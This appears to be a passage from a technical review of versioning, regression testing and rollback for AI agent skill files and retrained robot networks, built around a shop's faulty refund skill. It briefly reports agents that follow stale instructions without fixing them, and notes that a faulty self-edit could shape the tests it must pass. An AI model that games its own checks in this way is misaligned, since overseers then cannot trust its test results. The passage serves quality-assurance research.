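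*Contractual Skills* (2026) suggests that a team could give each high-risk skill two files: Markdown instructions for the model and a structured contract that a program can validate. This is sensible, but somebody has to keep the files consistent. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) found that mismatches between a skill's documents, code and environment are already widespread. An auditor of the refund skill might approve a rule in the contract that is missing from the instructions the agent reads.

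### Whether agents follow the skills they load

How often agents load a skill varies widely. *mimeo* (2026) turned public material by four well-known computer scientists into skills, and agents loaded them in only 5 of 16 runs, perhaps because a summary of someone's research agenda doesn't look very relevant to a code review. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) tested skills that described workflows. In simulated work for an online bank and a car insurer, agents read the skill in all five repetitions of every task, and the retail rate was almost as high. In investment banking and law, they did so for only 28% to 47% of tasks. A refund skill has a clear trigger, so the retail result is probably the better guide for the shop.

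Even small failure rates compound when a job needs several skills. *Skill Roulette* (2026) gives the example of a model that loads each of four skills independently with probability 0.6, and so loads all four only 13% of the time. If the shop's agent loaded each of its three skills with probability 0.9, it would load all three 73% of the time. The shop can avoid this by having the harness load the skills, or by putting the procedure directly into the agent's instructions.

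Agents that load a skill don't always follow it. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), pushing agents to use the skill they had received raised the share that read it to 94% on average, but they still skipped some of its steps and occasionally contradicted them. Most failures in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* also came after the agent had read the skill. This is expected when nearly every run reads the skill, but it means more reliable loading wouldn't have prevented those failures.

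A skill's reliability can also depend on the rest of the context. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex harness, running GPT-5.4-mini, on the same code-auditing task with the same 24 checks in contexts of different lengths. The agent passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context, and 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of relevant material. With only ten runs at each length, chance could explain part of the gap. Still, a customer-service agent partway through a long complaint may be less reliable than the same agent in a fresh test.

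A condition in prose therefore makes the right behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. If the shop can't tolerate a refund for goods that haven't arrived, it should put that condition in code and make the code the only route to the payment system. An agent that also has a general payment tool could pay a customer without opening the refund skill.

### Drift

Suppose the payment provider starts expecting amounts in pence instead of pounds. The refund skill still sends 20 for a £20 refund, so the customer gets 20p. Nobody has edited the skill, and the input is still a valid number. This is drift, a change in the outside world that makes an unchanged skill wrong. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help, because every stored version makes the same assumption about units.

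*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared agents before and after such changes in four task settings with two models. Some skills that had been useful became worse than having no skill, lowering performance by more than 10 percentage points or raising the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent succeeded as often as before but lost some of the savings the skill had brought, a loss that monitoring only the success rate would miss.

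The damage depended partly on how well the agent could compensate from what it observed. Agents can often compensate, but they tend not to fix the cause. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) tested three real, outdated instructions in the general instruction files that coding agents read every session. Across 732 runs, agents followed the outdated instructions when they were relevant to the task, sometimes even though the correct information was available elsewhere. When the outdated instruction was a test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly a third more tool calls than with the correct command, or about two more per run. The study detected no difference in the amount of work for the other two instructions. Agents generally recovered from the immediate failure, but none corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

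Asking agents to update their outdated skills has only partly worked so far. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested this on 1,158 skills from 57 software projects, after new releases had made some of the skills outdated. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, reports that the best of six agents scored 69.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary updates.

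Copying makes drift worse. Gao and colleagues identified 2,462 software-engineering skills that projects had copied from the registry, three quarters of them almost word for word. The projects never edited 1,295 of these copies, and 40% of those had originals that later changed. If the shop had copied its refund skill from a registry and the skill's author later fixed the problem with pence, the shop would probably never receive the fix.

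### Checking only the assumptions that matter

The simplest way to look for drift is to extract every web address, version number and setting from a skill and check whether each is still current. This produces many false alarms. The refund skill might contain the address of the payment system and a link to a help page. If the help page moves, the check flags the skill even though refunds still work.

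*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor that separates these cases before it checks anything. It first uses 15 families of text patterns to find items such as addresses, package versions and environment variables. A language model then adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a response. SkillGuard labels each item operational if the skill relies on it, or incidental if it does not, as with a comment or an example. A typical skill produces 15 to 40 of these records. SkillGuard compares only the operational ones with a list of known changes or, if there is no list, with live sources such as package registries. When a record fails, SkillGuard passes it to a model with the relevant part of the skill, to show what needs repair.

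To test this, the team built DriftBench, which contains 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, the change makes the skill outdated. A model generated 174 of these changes, and the other 107 came from real registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 pairs are controls, which should raise no alarm. The hardest are the 250 in which a value changes without affecting what the skill does.

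SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, while checks that skipped the labelling step had a false positive rate of 40%. It found 76% of the known changes with the best of five models, Qwen3.6-Plus, and 24% with the weakest. None of the five models raised a false alarm in this test.

The results were weaker without a list of known changes, which the shop wouldn't normally have. The team had identified 22 of 49 real skills as drifted beforehand. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, and the team later concluded that the other two had drifted as well. SkillGuard missed ten of the 22, a recall of 55%, so 10 of the 35 skills it passed as current were out of date. An alarm from SkillGuard is well worth acting on, but the absence of one is fairly weak evidence that a skill still works.

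A failed record also makes repair easier, though most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what has changed, in whatever format. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that the skill was outdated, it repaired 10% of cases in one attempt, compared with 60% when it had a plain description of the change and 78% when it had the failed record. They report that the difference between 60% and 78% was not statistically significant. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the file and the old one was gone, which doesn't show that the skill works. When the way of logging in to a service had changed, none of three repairs succeeded.

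SkillGuard might well miss the change from pounds to pence, since the refund skill may never mention its units. It handles addresses and version numbers best, and can overlook assumptions that are implicit or only show up when the skill runs. Soatto's method, selective maintenance, seems better suited here. It keeps the checks from earlier successful runs and replays them, without needing a description of what has changed or any further calls to a model. If the results differ in a way that conflicts with the skill, it repairs the affected part and validates the repair, or rebuilds the skill if that isn't enough. In the best cases, this raised accuracy by 67 percentage points and cut the number of steps by 37% compared with using the outdated skill. The shop would need a safe way to replay a refund, such as a test account with the payment provider. Any repair also creates a new version of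 the skill, which needs to pass its own tests before it goes live.

### What a version has to record

A version number on the refund skill's folder identifies the text and scripts inside it. The agent's behaviour also depends on the model, tools, permissions and environment that the skill assumes, so the shop needs to record those along with the version number.

| Part of the version | What to record | Whether the shop can restore it |
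|---|---|---|
| File | The whole folder, including scripts and reference documents | Yes |
| Model | The exact release and its settings, and the harness around it | Only while the supplier still offers that release |
| Tools | The version of every package and tool that the skill uses | Usually, along with any security flaws in them |
| Permissions | What the skill could read and change, and who approved it | Yes |
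| Environment | Each outside assumption, with the date of the last successful check | No |

After the environment, the model is the hardest of these for the shop to keep fixed. Peilivanidis complains that suppliers change models without changing their names, and that customers can't compare the old and new weights or go back to the old version. A supplier that offers fixed, dated releases solves part of this, until it withdraws them. If it doesn't offer them, the shop can at least keep a set of old orders and rerun them regularly to see whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

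Recording the tools is easier, but few skill authors seem to do it. The figures in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) imply that only about 6% of skills have dependencies that resolve to specific versions, although many of the others may not use outside packages. Specifying a version can also preserve its security flaws. About half of that 6% depended on a version with a publicly known flaw, and 78% of the affected skills had at least one flaw that was already public when the author published the skill. Restoring the refund skill's old packages would bring back their flaws too, so the shop may prefer to restore only the old instructions and keep the newer packages, but it would then need to test the new combination.

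Pang and colleagues have the strictest rule for permissions. Each human approval names a person, an action, a target, a scope and an exact version of the code, and it can be used only once. If the code changes afterwards, the approval and the test results both lapse. This happened at least once, and the system blocked reuse of the old results. In the period they audited, five changes reached the stage of approval for a test release, of which three went ahead and two stopped. This is a very small sample from one company, but it shows that a working business can operate with the rule.

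The shop could extend this rule to all five parts, so that a test result counts only for the combination that was tested. To follow it strictly, the shop would have to retest the refund skill after every supplier update, including those it never hears about. It would probably be more realistic to retest after every change the shop knows of, and on a regular schedule to catch the rest.

It would also change what the shop can expect from its rollback on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's folder brings back the file and perhaps the permissions. But if the payment provider switched to pence on Tuesday, Monday's tests don't cover how the restored skill works with the new format.

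## Regression tests and rollback for skill files

The shop could have caught its faulty refund skill on Monday evening by running it on a few orders that the old version had handled correctly. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, and programmers look for regressions by rerunning the same tests after every edit. Skill files arguably need such tests more than ordinary code does, because some agents can rewrite their own skills hundreds of times without anyone reading the changes.

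### What agents lose as they learn

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested whether agents get worse at old tasks as they adapt to new ones. They let agents adapt to one set of tasks and then another, and retested them on the first set. They ran this test separately for four things an agent can rewrite: its workflow (the steps and prompts that the harness follows), its skills, its model and its memory. In each case they compared ordinary adaptation with their own method, which discourages destructive changes.

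| What the agent rewrote | Old tasks | New tasks | Old-task score, ordinary | Old-task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | Complex customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | Geometry, then number theory | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Model (Llama 3.2 3B, through an adapter) | Anatomy | Biochemistry, then dentistry | 68.9% | 70.3% |
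| Memory (average over two models) | Three areas of mathematics | Geometry | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Both scores in each row were measured after the new tasks, so the table shows how much the protection saved rather than how much the agents lost. For memory, the average beforehand was 83.9%, so ordinary updates lowered it by 2.3 points. For skills and models, Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on the first subject kept falling as later subjects were added. The 11-point gap for workflows is much larger than the others, but it comes from about eight of only 68 simple tasks.

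The causes may be more useful to the shop than the averages. After failures on complex tasks, the workflows gained extra checks, until they rejected harmless actions on simple tasks. The skill library held at most 30 skills and discarded the least used when full, so new number theory skills gradually replaced the geometry ones. The shop can avoid this loss by keeping every folder. It is harder to prevent checks from accumulating, because each one is a reasonable response to a real failure.

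The team's protection adds a penalty for change. Let $R$ be the state of whatever the agent is rewriting, and $\mathcal{L}_t(R)$ its average loss on the current tasks. The agent then looks for the state that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t(R)+\lambda\,\Omega_t(R,R_{t-1})$$

where $\Omega_t$ measures how far the agent has moved from what supported its earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For skills, this meant merging similar entries before adding new ones and protecting useful old ones from deletion. Such a penalty limits how much a skill changes, but it doesn't show which refunds a particular edit would get wrong. One altered line can do more damage than a complete rewrite.

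### Tests built from past runs

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches tests to each skill instead. Its system, SRT, keeps records of up to 64 past runs of a skill, including failures. Each record holds the request, every tool call, the final answer and whether that answer was correct. A language model then writes eight tests from these records, using reworded versions of the old requests. There are three types of test, which might look like this for the refund skill.

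| Type | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The result is still correct | A customer who returns one £20 item from an order of four gets £20 |
| Trace | The agent still takes a necessary step | The agent reads the warehouse record before it calls the payment system |
| Negative | The agent avoids a known mistake | The agent does not pay again after a payment has timed out |

Where possible, ordinary code checks whether the skill has passed. Five language model judges vote on answers that need interpretation. The model that writes the tests also labels each test as critical or a warning.

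Trace tests catch edits that leave the old answers intact. Yi and colleagues give the example of a search skill that removes duplicate passages before ranking them. An edit improves the ranking method but drops the deduplication step. The answers stay the same whenever there are no duplicates, so the outcome tests may pass, but a trace test for the missing step fails. Similarly, a refund skill that no longer checks the warehouse would still pay the right amount for every old order whose return had arrived.

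### Commit, repair or reject

When an agent proposes an edit, SRT runs the edited skill on all eight tests and does one of three things:

- If the skill passes everything, SRT commits the edit as the new version.
- If it fails more than four critical tests, SRT rejects the edit and keeps the old version.
- Otherwise, SRT sends the failures back to the model that proposed the edit, along with the expected behaviour, and runs all eight tests again on the revised skill. After three unsuccessful repairs, it rejects the edit.

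Monday's refund skill would fail the outcome test in the table and go to repair. The model would receive the failed result, a refund of £80 where £20 was correct, and the new version would go live only after passing all eight tests. But the test would catch this error only if the shop's records include a partial return. Monday's update was meant to handle orders of several items, so there may have been few earlier runs of that kind to build tests from. Regression tests cover what a skill could already do, so new behaviour needs its own tests.

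The tests stay fixed while the model repairs an edit, because a faulty edit can otherwise influence the tests it has to pass. Yi and colleagues measured how many of the repaired edits that SRT accepted still damaged old tasks. The share was 9% with fixed tests, 13% when a model wrote new tests from the same history at each attempt, and 24% when it wrote them after seeing the edit.

Agents also merge, delete and add skills, and each of these has its own rule.

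| Proposed change | Share of proposals | Tests it must pass | Rejected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 71% | The skill's own tests | 10% |
| Merge | 7% | The tests of both old skills | 15% |
| Deletion | 4% | The deleted skill's tests, using the skills that remain | 20% |
| Addition | 18% | None | 0% |

The rule for deletions is good because it protects the capability rather than the file. The shop could delete its refund skill only if the remaining skills still handled refunds correctly. The obvious gap is that SRT adds new skills without testing them, because they have no past runs. The agent might then start choosing a new skill for jobs that the refund skill used to do. The shop could close much of this gap by rerunning the existing skills' tests whenever it adds a skill.

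### A bound on erosion

Yi and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that an accepted edit can do. Take the $n$ old tasks that depend on a skill and score each one from 0 to 1. Let $d_t$ be the score on task $t$ before the edit minus the score after it, so that erosion, $\Delta$, is the average of $d_t$. A task is covered if passing the tests guarantees that its score has not dropped, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the share of tasks that are covered. For a covered task, $d_t$ is at most 0. For any other task it is at most 1, because no score can fall further than that. Adding these up gives

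$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t d_t\;\le\;\frac{n\,\mathrm{Cov}\cdot 0+n(1-\mathrm{Cov})\cdot 1}{n}=1-\mathrm{Cov}$$

If the tests cover 86 of 100 old orders, an accepted edit can lower the average score by at most 14 points.

The bound holds only if the tests are right about every covered task and only one skill changes at a time. It also weights every task equally, so, like the average test scores discussed earlier, it could hide a failure on every order with several items.

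Yi and colleagues extend the bound to account for test errors. If tests wrongly clear a covered task with probability at most $\epsilon$, expected erosion is at most $1-\mathrm{Cov}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}$. The measured error rate was 2.5% for tests that code could decide and 7% for those that needed judges. With 86% coverage, these errors raise the limit from 14 points to about 16 and 20 points, respectively.

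Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can see directly which tasks a test guarantees. Yi and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a task as covered if it belongs to the same group of similar tasks as one of the tests. An accepted edit lowered the score on 4.0% of covered tasks and 18% of the others, so coverage predicts where scores will drop. But covered tasks were so numerous that they still accounted for 58% of all erosion, whereas perfect tests would have prevented any erosion among them.

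The bound applies to a single edit. With a fixed set of perfect tests, it would hold for any number of edits, since covered tasks would never regress. But fixed tests gradually stop matching what people ask for, and in the experiments they covered only 71% of old tasks. SRT therefore rewrites its tests every 50 rounds, which raised coverage to 86%. Rewriting also removes some old protection. The final tests covered only 78% of the task groups that the first ones had covered, or 91% if SRT carried over all its critical tests.

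### What SRT preserved and what it caught

The team added SRT to four existing systems that rewrite skills and ran each on three sets of tasks, for 600 or 1,000 rounds. In all twelve combinations, accuracy on old tasks ended higher than without SRT, by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. SRT cut average erosion from 13.9 to 5.0 points. That seems a good trade for a shop, where broken refunds do more harm than slightly slower improvement.

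The combination with the most erosion allows a comparison with other methods.

| Method | Erosion on old tasks | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 points | 62.4% |
| Replaying old tasks | 13.1 points | 58.5% |
| One-off check of each edit by a model | 10.2 points | 59.3% |
| Penalty from Yu and colleagues, strong setting | 7.9 points | 49.1% |
| SRT without repair | 7.6 points | 57.7% |
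| SRT | 7.3 points | 60.9% |

The strong penalty prevented nearly as much erosion as SRT did, but it also prevented a lot of learning. Repair made little difference to erosion. It mainly helped by rescuing useful edits, cutting the share that SRT finally rejected from 29% to 14%.

Keeping the same tests from one edit to the next mostly saves running time and matters less for accuracy. When a model wrote eight new tests for every edit and the system still allowed repairs, erosion was 7.1 points, about the same as with SRT's permanent tests, but running time rose by 23.1%, compared with 14.0% for SRT. On an equal budget, the new tests did worse, with erosion of 8.9 points. Permanent tests also make it easier to trace why SRT rejected an edit.

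The team measured detection directly by planting 300 harmful edits among 300 harmless ones. SRT missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful edits caught with the share of rejections that were correct, was 0.90 out of 1. On 150 edits that agents had proposed themselves, its F1 score was 0.85.

The results were weaker on edits made by people. Yi and colleagues replayed 204 changes from the history of a public skill library, 23 of which had broken something that was later fixed. SRT would have rejected seven of those 23, sent four to repair and passed twelve. It would also have rejected nine changes that had no such later fix, although some of these may have caused harm that nobody fixed. The changes come from only one project, but they are probably closer to the shop's situation than the planted edits.

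The tests also help human reviewers. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgements about whether an edit was harmful. Showing them the tests raised their accuracy from 54.8% to 84.6% and cut the median review time from 95 seconds to 61. Without the tests, their accuracy was not far above guessing, which suggests that reading a changed skill file is a poor way to check it. SRT's decisions were correct for about 90% of the planted edits, so reviewers may add more by looking for behaviour that the tests don't cover.

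Yi and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five models, with one model running the agent and one writing the tests. For every agent, the worst test writer was the model the agent ran on, perhaps because the two share blind spots. If the shop's agent runs on one company's model, a model from another company should probably write its tests.

### What the tests miss

Among the planted edits, SRT most often missed those that made a skill too narrow. In one case, an edit restricted a skill to a single customer, and none of the eight tests involved anybody else. A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. If 5% of the shop's past refunds involve several items and it picks eight of them at random as tests, the chance that at least one test has several items is

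$$1-0.95^8\approx 0.34$$

SRT doesn't choose at random, so it should do better than this. Going from eight tests to twelve reduced the share of narrowing edits it missed from 14% to 9%.

Simultaneous edits to several skills are harder to test. Each skill can pass its own tests while the combination fails, for example if the lookup skill starts to store prices in pence and the refund skill still reads them as pounds. Yi and colleagues added joint tests that run after all the edits are in place. These caught 71% of the regressions that the separate tests had missed for pairs of skills that shared a piece of code, and 52% for groups of five skills with various shared parts. Editing one skill at a time avoids part of this problem, though some fixes need coordinated changes.

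SRT also runs each test from a clean starting state. This makes the tests repeatable but hides faults that build up between runs, such as a setting that one refund leaves switched on for the next. SRT missed 34% of planted faults of this kind (F1 0.74). It did worst on edits that triggered an irreversible action too early, such as sending a message before checking it, and missed 47% of them (F1 0.61). For payments and emails, the shop would also need a check when the agent acts.

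### Gates based on scores

Some systems use a much simpler procedure to decide which edits to keep. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes one change at a time, and the system scores the new set of skills on a fixed group of validation tasks. It keeps the change if the total beats the best score so far and otherwise restores the previous skills. With this rule and a growing collection of notes about past attempts, the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash on five sets of tasks rose from 49.5% to 68.1%.

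Accepting edits that raise the total score is a reasonable way to find better skills but a weak way to protect old ones, because the total can rise while performance on one type of task collapses. Suppose the refund skill gets 89 of 95 single-item orders and all five multi-item orders right, for a total of 94. An edit that fixes the six failed single-item orders but breaks all five multi-item orders scores 95, so the gate accepts it.

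The gate is also noisy, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Their validation sets had between 10 and 40 tasks, so one lucky answer could raise the score on the smallest set by ten percentage points. A lucky score can let in a bad edit and raise the score that every later edit has to beat. They averaged their results over three complete runs to allow for this, but a team would normally run the process once and use the result.

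Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, deal with the problem of totals by setting a minimum for each category. Their system maintains the skills of an agent at the bank BMO that audits documents for mortgage applications. A new set of skills must keep at least 95% of the starting score in every category:

$$\mathrm{PR}_c(\text{new})\ge 0.95\,\mathrm{PR}_c(\text{start})\quad\text{for every category } c$$

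The system compares each edit with the score from the start of the maintenance run. If it instead compared each edit with the one before, ten edits in a row could lower a category's score from 80% to 48% without breaking the rule. The starting score resets between runs, so small losses could still add up over months.

In one run, the rule blocked four of nine candidates, all of which had looked better overall than a version the system was already keeping. Such trades can therefore be common, though some of the four may have been blocked by chance. The run used only 40 current cases, about 13 per category, so a single case could put a candidate over the 5% limit.

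ESCROW also keeps a pool of cases that earlier runs resolved and retests a sample of them with every new candidate. Shu and colleagues tested the pool on four successive batches of 210 production cases. The score on all cases so far stayed near 0.84 with the pool, but fell from 0.857 to 0.70 over the four rounds without it. The agent learned from new cases about as well either way. This is good evidence that retesting old cases prevents regressions in production work. But the score counts a case as solved if at least one of three attempts is right, and a refund skill usually gets only one attempt.

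### Proof against a specification

Tests and scores cover only the cases that somebody has tried. *SEVerA* (2026) replaces part of this checking with proof. A person supplies a formal specification, which every version must satisfy on all inputs. A language model proposes an agent program in which each call to a model has its own contract and a verified fallback. A verifier checks the whole program against the specification and returns an error to the language model if the check fails. The system tunes the program for better performance only after it passes this check, and it does not guarantee that performance.

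The shop could specify that no refund may exceed the price of the items the warehouse has recorded as returned. A proof of this would rule out the £80 refund on every possible order, including types nobody thought to test. The guarantee would also hold after any number of edits, because each new version would have to satisfy the same rule.

But somebody has to write the rule, and a rule usually captures only part of the job. A skill that never refunds anybody would satisfy this one. The proof also depends on assumptions about the outside world, so it wouldn't prevent a wrong payment if the warehouse recorded the wrong item. The shop would probably do best to use proof for a few strict limits on money and ordinary tests for everything else.

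The four approaches would need different things to stop the edit that breaks orders with several items.

| Gate | What it compares | What it needs to stop that edit |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSkill | Total score with the best so far | Enough such orders in the validation set to lower the total |
| ESCROW | Score in each category with the start of the run | A separate category for such orders |
| SRT | Behaviour with tests from past runs | At least one test with such an order |
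| SEVerA | The program with a formal specification | A rule about the amount paid |

Each of them depends on a person or a model having identified that orders with several items are different. Developers who retrain a robot's neural network use similar gates, but each new version is a new set of weights.

### When a test protects an old mistake

A test built from past behaviour can preserve faults as well as capabilities. Suppose the refund skill has always left out the delivery charge, and whoever checked the old runs marked them as correct. SRT then has a test that requires a £20 refund when the customer should get £23. When somebody fixes the skill, the test fails, and the repair step may put the mistake back.

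If a new version of a skill fails a test but its result matches an independent correct answer for that case, SRT retires the test and accepts the fix. Yi and colleagues checked this on 60 skills whose faulty results they had deliberately recorded as correct. Without retirement, SRT blocked 31% of the proper fixes, and repair turned 9% of them back into the original fault. With retirement, those figures fell to 8% and 2%, while the share of harmful edits that SRT missed rose from 11% to 12%.

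This helps only if the shop gets the right answer from a source other than the old runs. If its reference answers also leave out the delivery charge, the test stays. A policy change raises the same issue, because a refund that was correct under the old policy becomes a mistake. The shop has to update its reference answers before it updates the skill.

Rolling back a skill can also leave it open to the same fault. SRT stores each version with the tests that admitted it, so on Wednesday the shop could restore the old refund skill and its tests together. But Monday's faulty version passed those tests, and the same fault would pass them again. SRT might not add the missing test by itself. It discards any new test that the live version fails, so it could not have added one against the £80 refund while the faulty version was live. After the rollback, it builds tests only from runs of the restored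 version, which never made that mistake.

WikiSkill handles this better because it keeps its notes when it restores old skills. The notes include the text of each rejected edit and its score, so that the agent doesn't propose the same edit again. In an experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, removing the notes lowered the average score on four sets of tasks from 63.7% to 48.7%. The shop should likewise keep the record of what went wrong when it restores the old folder. It should also add the £80 refund to the tests by hand.

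## Versioning and rollback of retrained robot skills

Suppose the shop also has a warehouse robot that puts returned items back on the shelves. Its skills are neural networks, which the supplier retrains as the robot gains experience. The shop can keep every version and test each new one before use, as it does with skill files. But retraining doesn't produce a readable list of what the robot now does differently.

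A new network is harder to release than a new program. It can succeed once and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, so a single test is weak evidence that it works. A broken program often stops with an error message, whereas a network that has got worse still moves the robot arm, so the decline can go unnoticed. In *Learning Without Losing Identity*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built versioning, an admission gate and rollback around such networks and measured what each achieved.

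In the revised version of their paper, they report that they compared their code with their description of it and found that several parts had never worked as described. They withdrew much of what an earlier version had claimed.

### A fixed layer above replaceable networks

In this design, a decision layer plans the task and stays fixed while the robot learns, and the modules below it carry out the plan. Each module has its own weights, so retraining one doesn't change the weights of the others. Each also has stated inputs and outputs and a description of what it does and when it applies. A registry keeps earlier versions of each module, so rolling one back means loading its old weights.

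Keeping the decision layer fixed makes changes easier to trace. If both layers kept learning, a drop in performance after an update could come from either. To check that nothing altered the fixed layer by accident, Qin and colleagues gave it the same 100 test states after each of 20 rounds of training, and its output never changed. Two systems with the same set of networks both averaged 55.6% on the main measure of success, one with a fixed layer and the other with a layer that kept learning. However, with three runs of each, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also hardly tested the layer's decisions, because a timetable chose which network controlled the robot.

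### Why the live version may not be the cause

A registry and a log let the shop trace a failure to the version that controlled the robot at the time, but this provenance doesn't establish what caused the failure. Suppose the robot drops a vase an hour after an update to its grasping skill. The old version might have dropped the vase too. The camera might have slipped, or the skill that ran before it might have left the vase at an awkward angle. Keeping the decision layer fixed rules out a change in that layer as the cause, but it doesn't rule out changes in the robot's hardware or surroundings.

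If the shop restored the old version and the robot then handled the vase without dropping it, that one success would be weak evidence that the update caused the failure. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) ran a network in simulation from 100 starting states, then repeated the test with the same weights and random seed. The total number of successes was identical, but 22 of the 100 attempts had a different outcome. To show that the update was responsible, the shop would have to run both versions many times from matching starting states and compare how often each one drops the vase.

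### Admission as a statistical test

The same comparison can also be used to decide whether to release a version. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) sets it up as a hypothesis test that starts by assuming the new network is no better than the old one. A release check can err by rejecting a version that is fine or by admitting one that is worse.

The table gives both error rates for a hypothetical skill that succeeds half the time. The gate runs the old and new versions separately and rejects the new one if its success rate is lower than the old one's by more than the tolerated drop.

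| Attempts per version | Tolerated drop | Chance of rejecting an equally good version | Chance of admitting a version 20 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 45% | 7% |
| 30 | 10 points | 18% | 25% |
| 30 | 20 points | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 10 points | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 30 attempts, changing the tolerance reduces one error only by increasing the other. More attempts reduce both, but 300 attempts per version would take a long time on a real robot. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error at about 30 percentage points for 10 attempts and 10 points for 100 when the true success rate is near one half.

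Other methods can achieve the same precision with fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference with conventional reliability if both versions start from the same positions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials by scoring partial progress and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Qin and colleagues' gate also scores partial progress, using the simulator's reward throughout each attempt.

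### What the gate and the detector caught

They tested the gate on a simulated task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. They did four runs with different random seeds, each with 13 rounds of training. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the newly trained version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights. This gave twelve planted regressions, which they used to compare three ways of releasing updates.

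| | Gate | No protection | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Admit a version only if its average reward is within 10% of the current version's, over 30 attempts each | Admit every version | Admit every version, then restore the previous one if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds |
| Planted regressions caught | 12 of 12, before release | None | 9 of 12, after release |
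| Average loss of reward when a regression was planted | None | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Action taken against undamaged versions | Rejected 22.5% | None | No rollbacks |

The gate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the amount of noise so that a damaged version would fall well below the gate's threshold. The twelve versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of reward, against a tolerance of 10%, so the gate was nearly certain to reject them. The result doesn't show how the gate would treat an update that loses 11%, or one that fails only with certain objects, such as vases.

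The 22.5% is more informative. It averages four runs in which the gate rejected 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% of the undamaged versions. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a network worse and nobody checked which versions were sound. A looser gate would have rejected fewer undamaged versions, but a gate with a 20% tolerance would also have accepted four of the planted regressions, because those four lowered performance by less than 20%.

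The detector's three misses all came from one run, in which the damaged versions lowered reward by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all within the detector's 15% tolerance. The team then tested it twelve times at each of several damage levels. It never triggered on undamaged networks or on noise of up to 0.2 standard deviations, but it triggered in 5 of 12 tests at 0.35 and 11 of 12 at 0.5. The shop should therefore expect this kind of detector to miss small regressions. Several small regressions in a row could also lower the median it compares against, so that a large total loss never triggers it.

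A gate and a detector work best together because the gate tests a version before the robot depends on it, and the detector can catch problems that appear only in use. The gate's main drawback is that it requires 60 extra attempts per round.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much rollback helps once it has been triggered. Performance recovered in about one round with rollback, but it recovered just as quickly without rollback in eleven of the twelve cases. This may be because the training program already kept the best version of each network in all three setups. Rollback was also incomplete. It restored the old weights, but the training program's recorded best score could still come from the version that had just been removed. A later update might then have to beat a score that the restored network never achieved.

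### Scores that change from run to run

Qin and colleagues' main measure was the best success rate in any of 20 rounds, with 30 attempts per round. Their system reached 73.3%, 23.3% and 70.0% in three runs that differed only in their random seeds. Its average of 55.6% was well above the best rival method's average of 33.3%, but its weakest run was below the rival's average. They concluded that single runs are not enough to rank the methods.

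Even reusing the seed didn't reproduce the result, because the seed was never passed to the part of the simulator that places the objects. Another run of the system with the same seed as the 73.3% run succeeded in only 9 of 600 attempts, so no round can have scored above 30%.

Noisy scores also affect rollback. Yu describes a training campaign whose best version scored 63% in 100 attempts but only 56.5% over 1,200. Yu estimates that picking the highest of 27 such scores overstates the true rate by 9.8 points on average. If the shop rolls its robot back to the version with the best recorded score, that version will probably perform worse than its score suggests, so the shop should retest it first. Yu's system also marks a network's score as out of date whenever somebody retrains the network, although no real run had yet triggered this rule.

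A strict gate can also reject a lot of real progress. In Yu's tests on eight successive versions of one network, the strictest gate wrongly promoted a version about once in 1,000 runs. However, the versions it selected averaged 50% on tasks held back for the final test, while the last version scored 60%. Taking the latest version works best when a network keeps improving, as this one did. If a network got worse late in training, the gate would probably do better.

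### Four networks and a clock

In the earlier version of their paper, Qin and colleagues argued that separate modules also make a robot perform better. Four networks that took turns scored far higher than a single network, but together they had received ten times as much training. The team therefore gave one network as much training as the four had in total and compared the two setups over the first eight rounds, with four runs of each.

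| | One network | Four networks rotated by a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps per round | 200,000 | 50,000 for each network |
| Average peak success | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Attempts in which the peg was fully in at some point | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| Share of those attempts that still had it in at the end | 0.734 | 0.023 |

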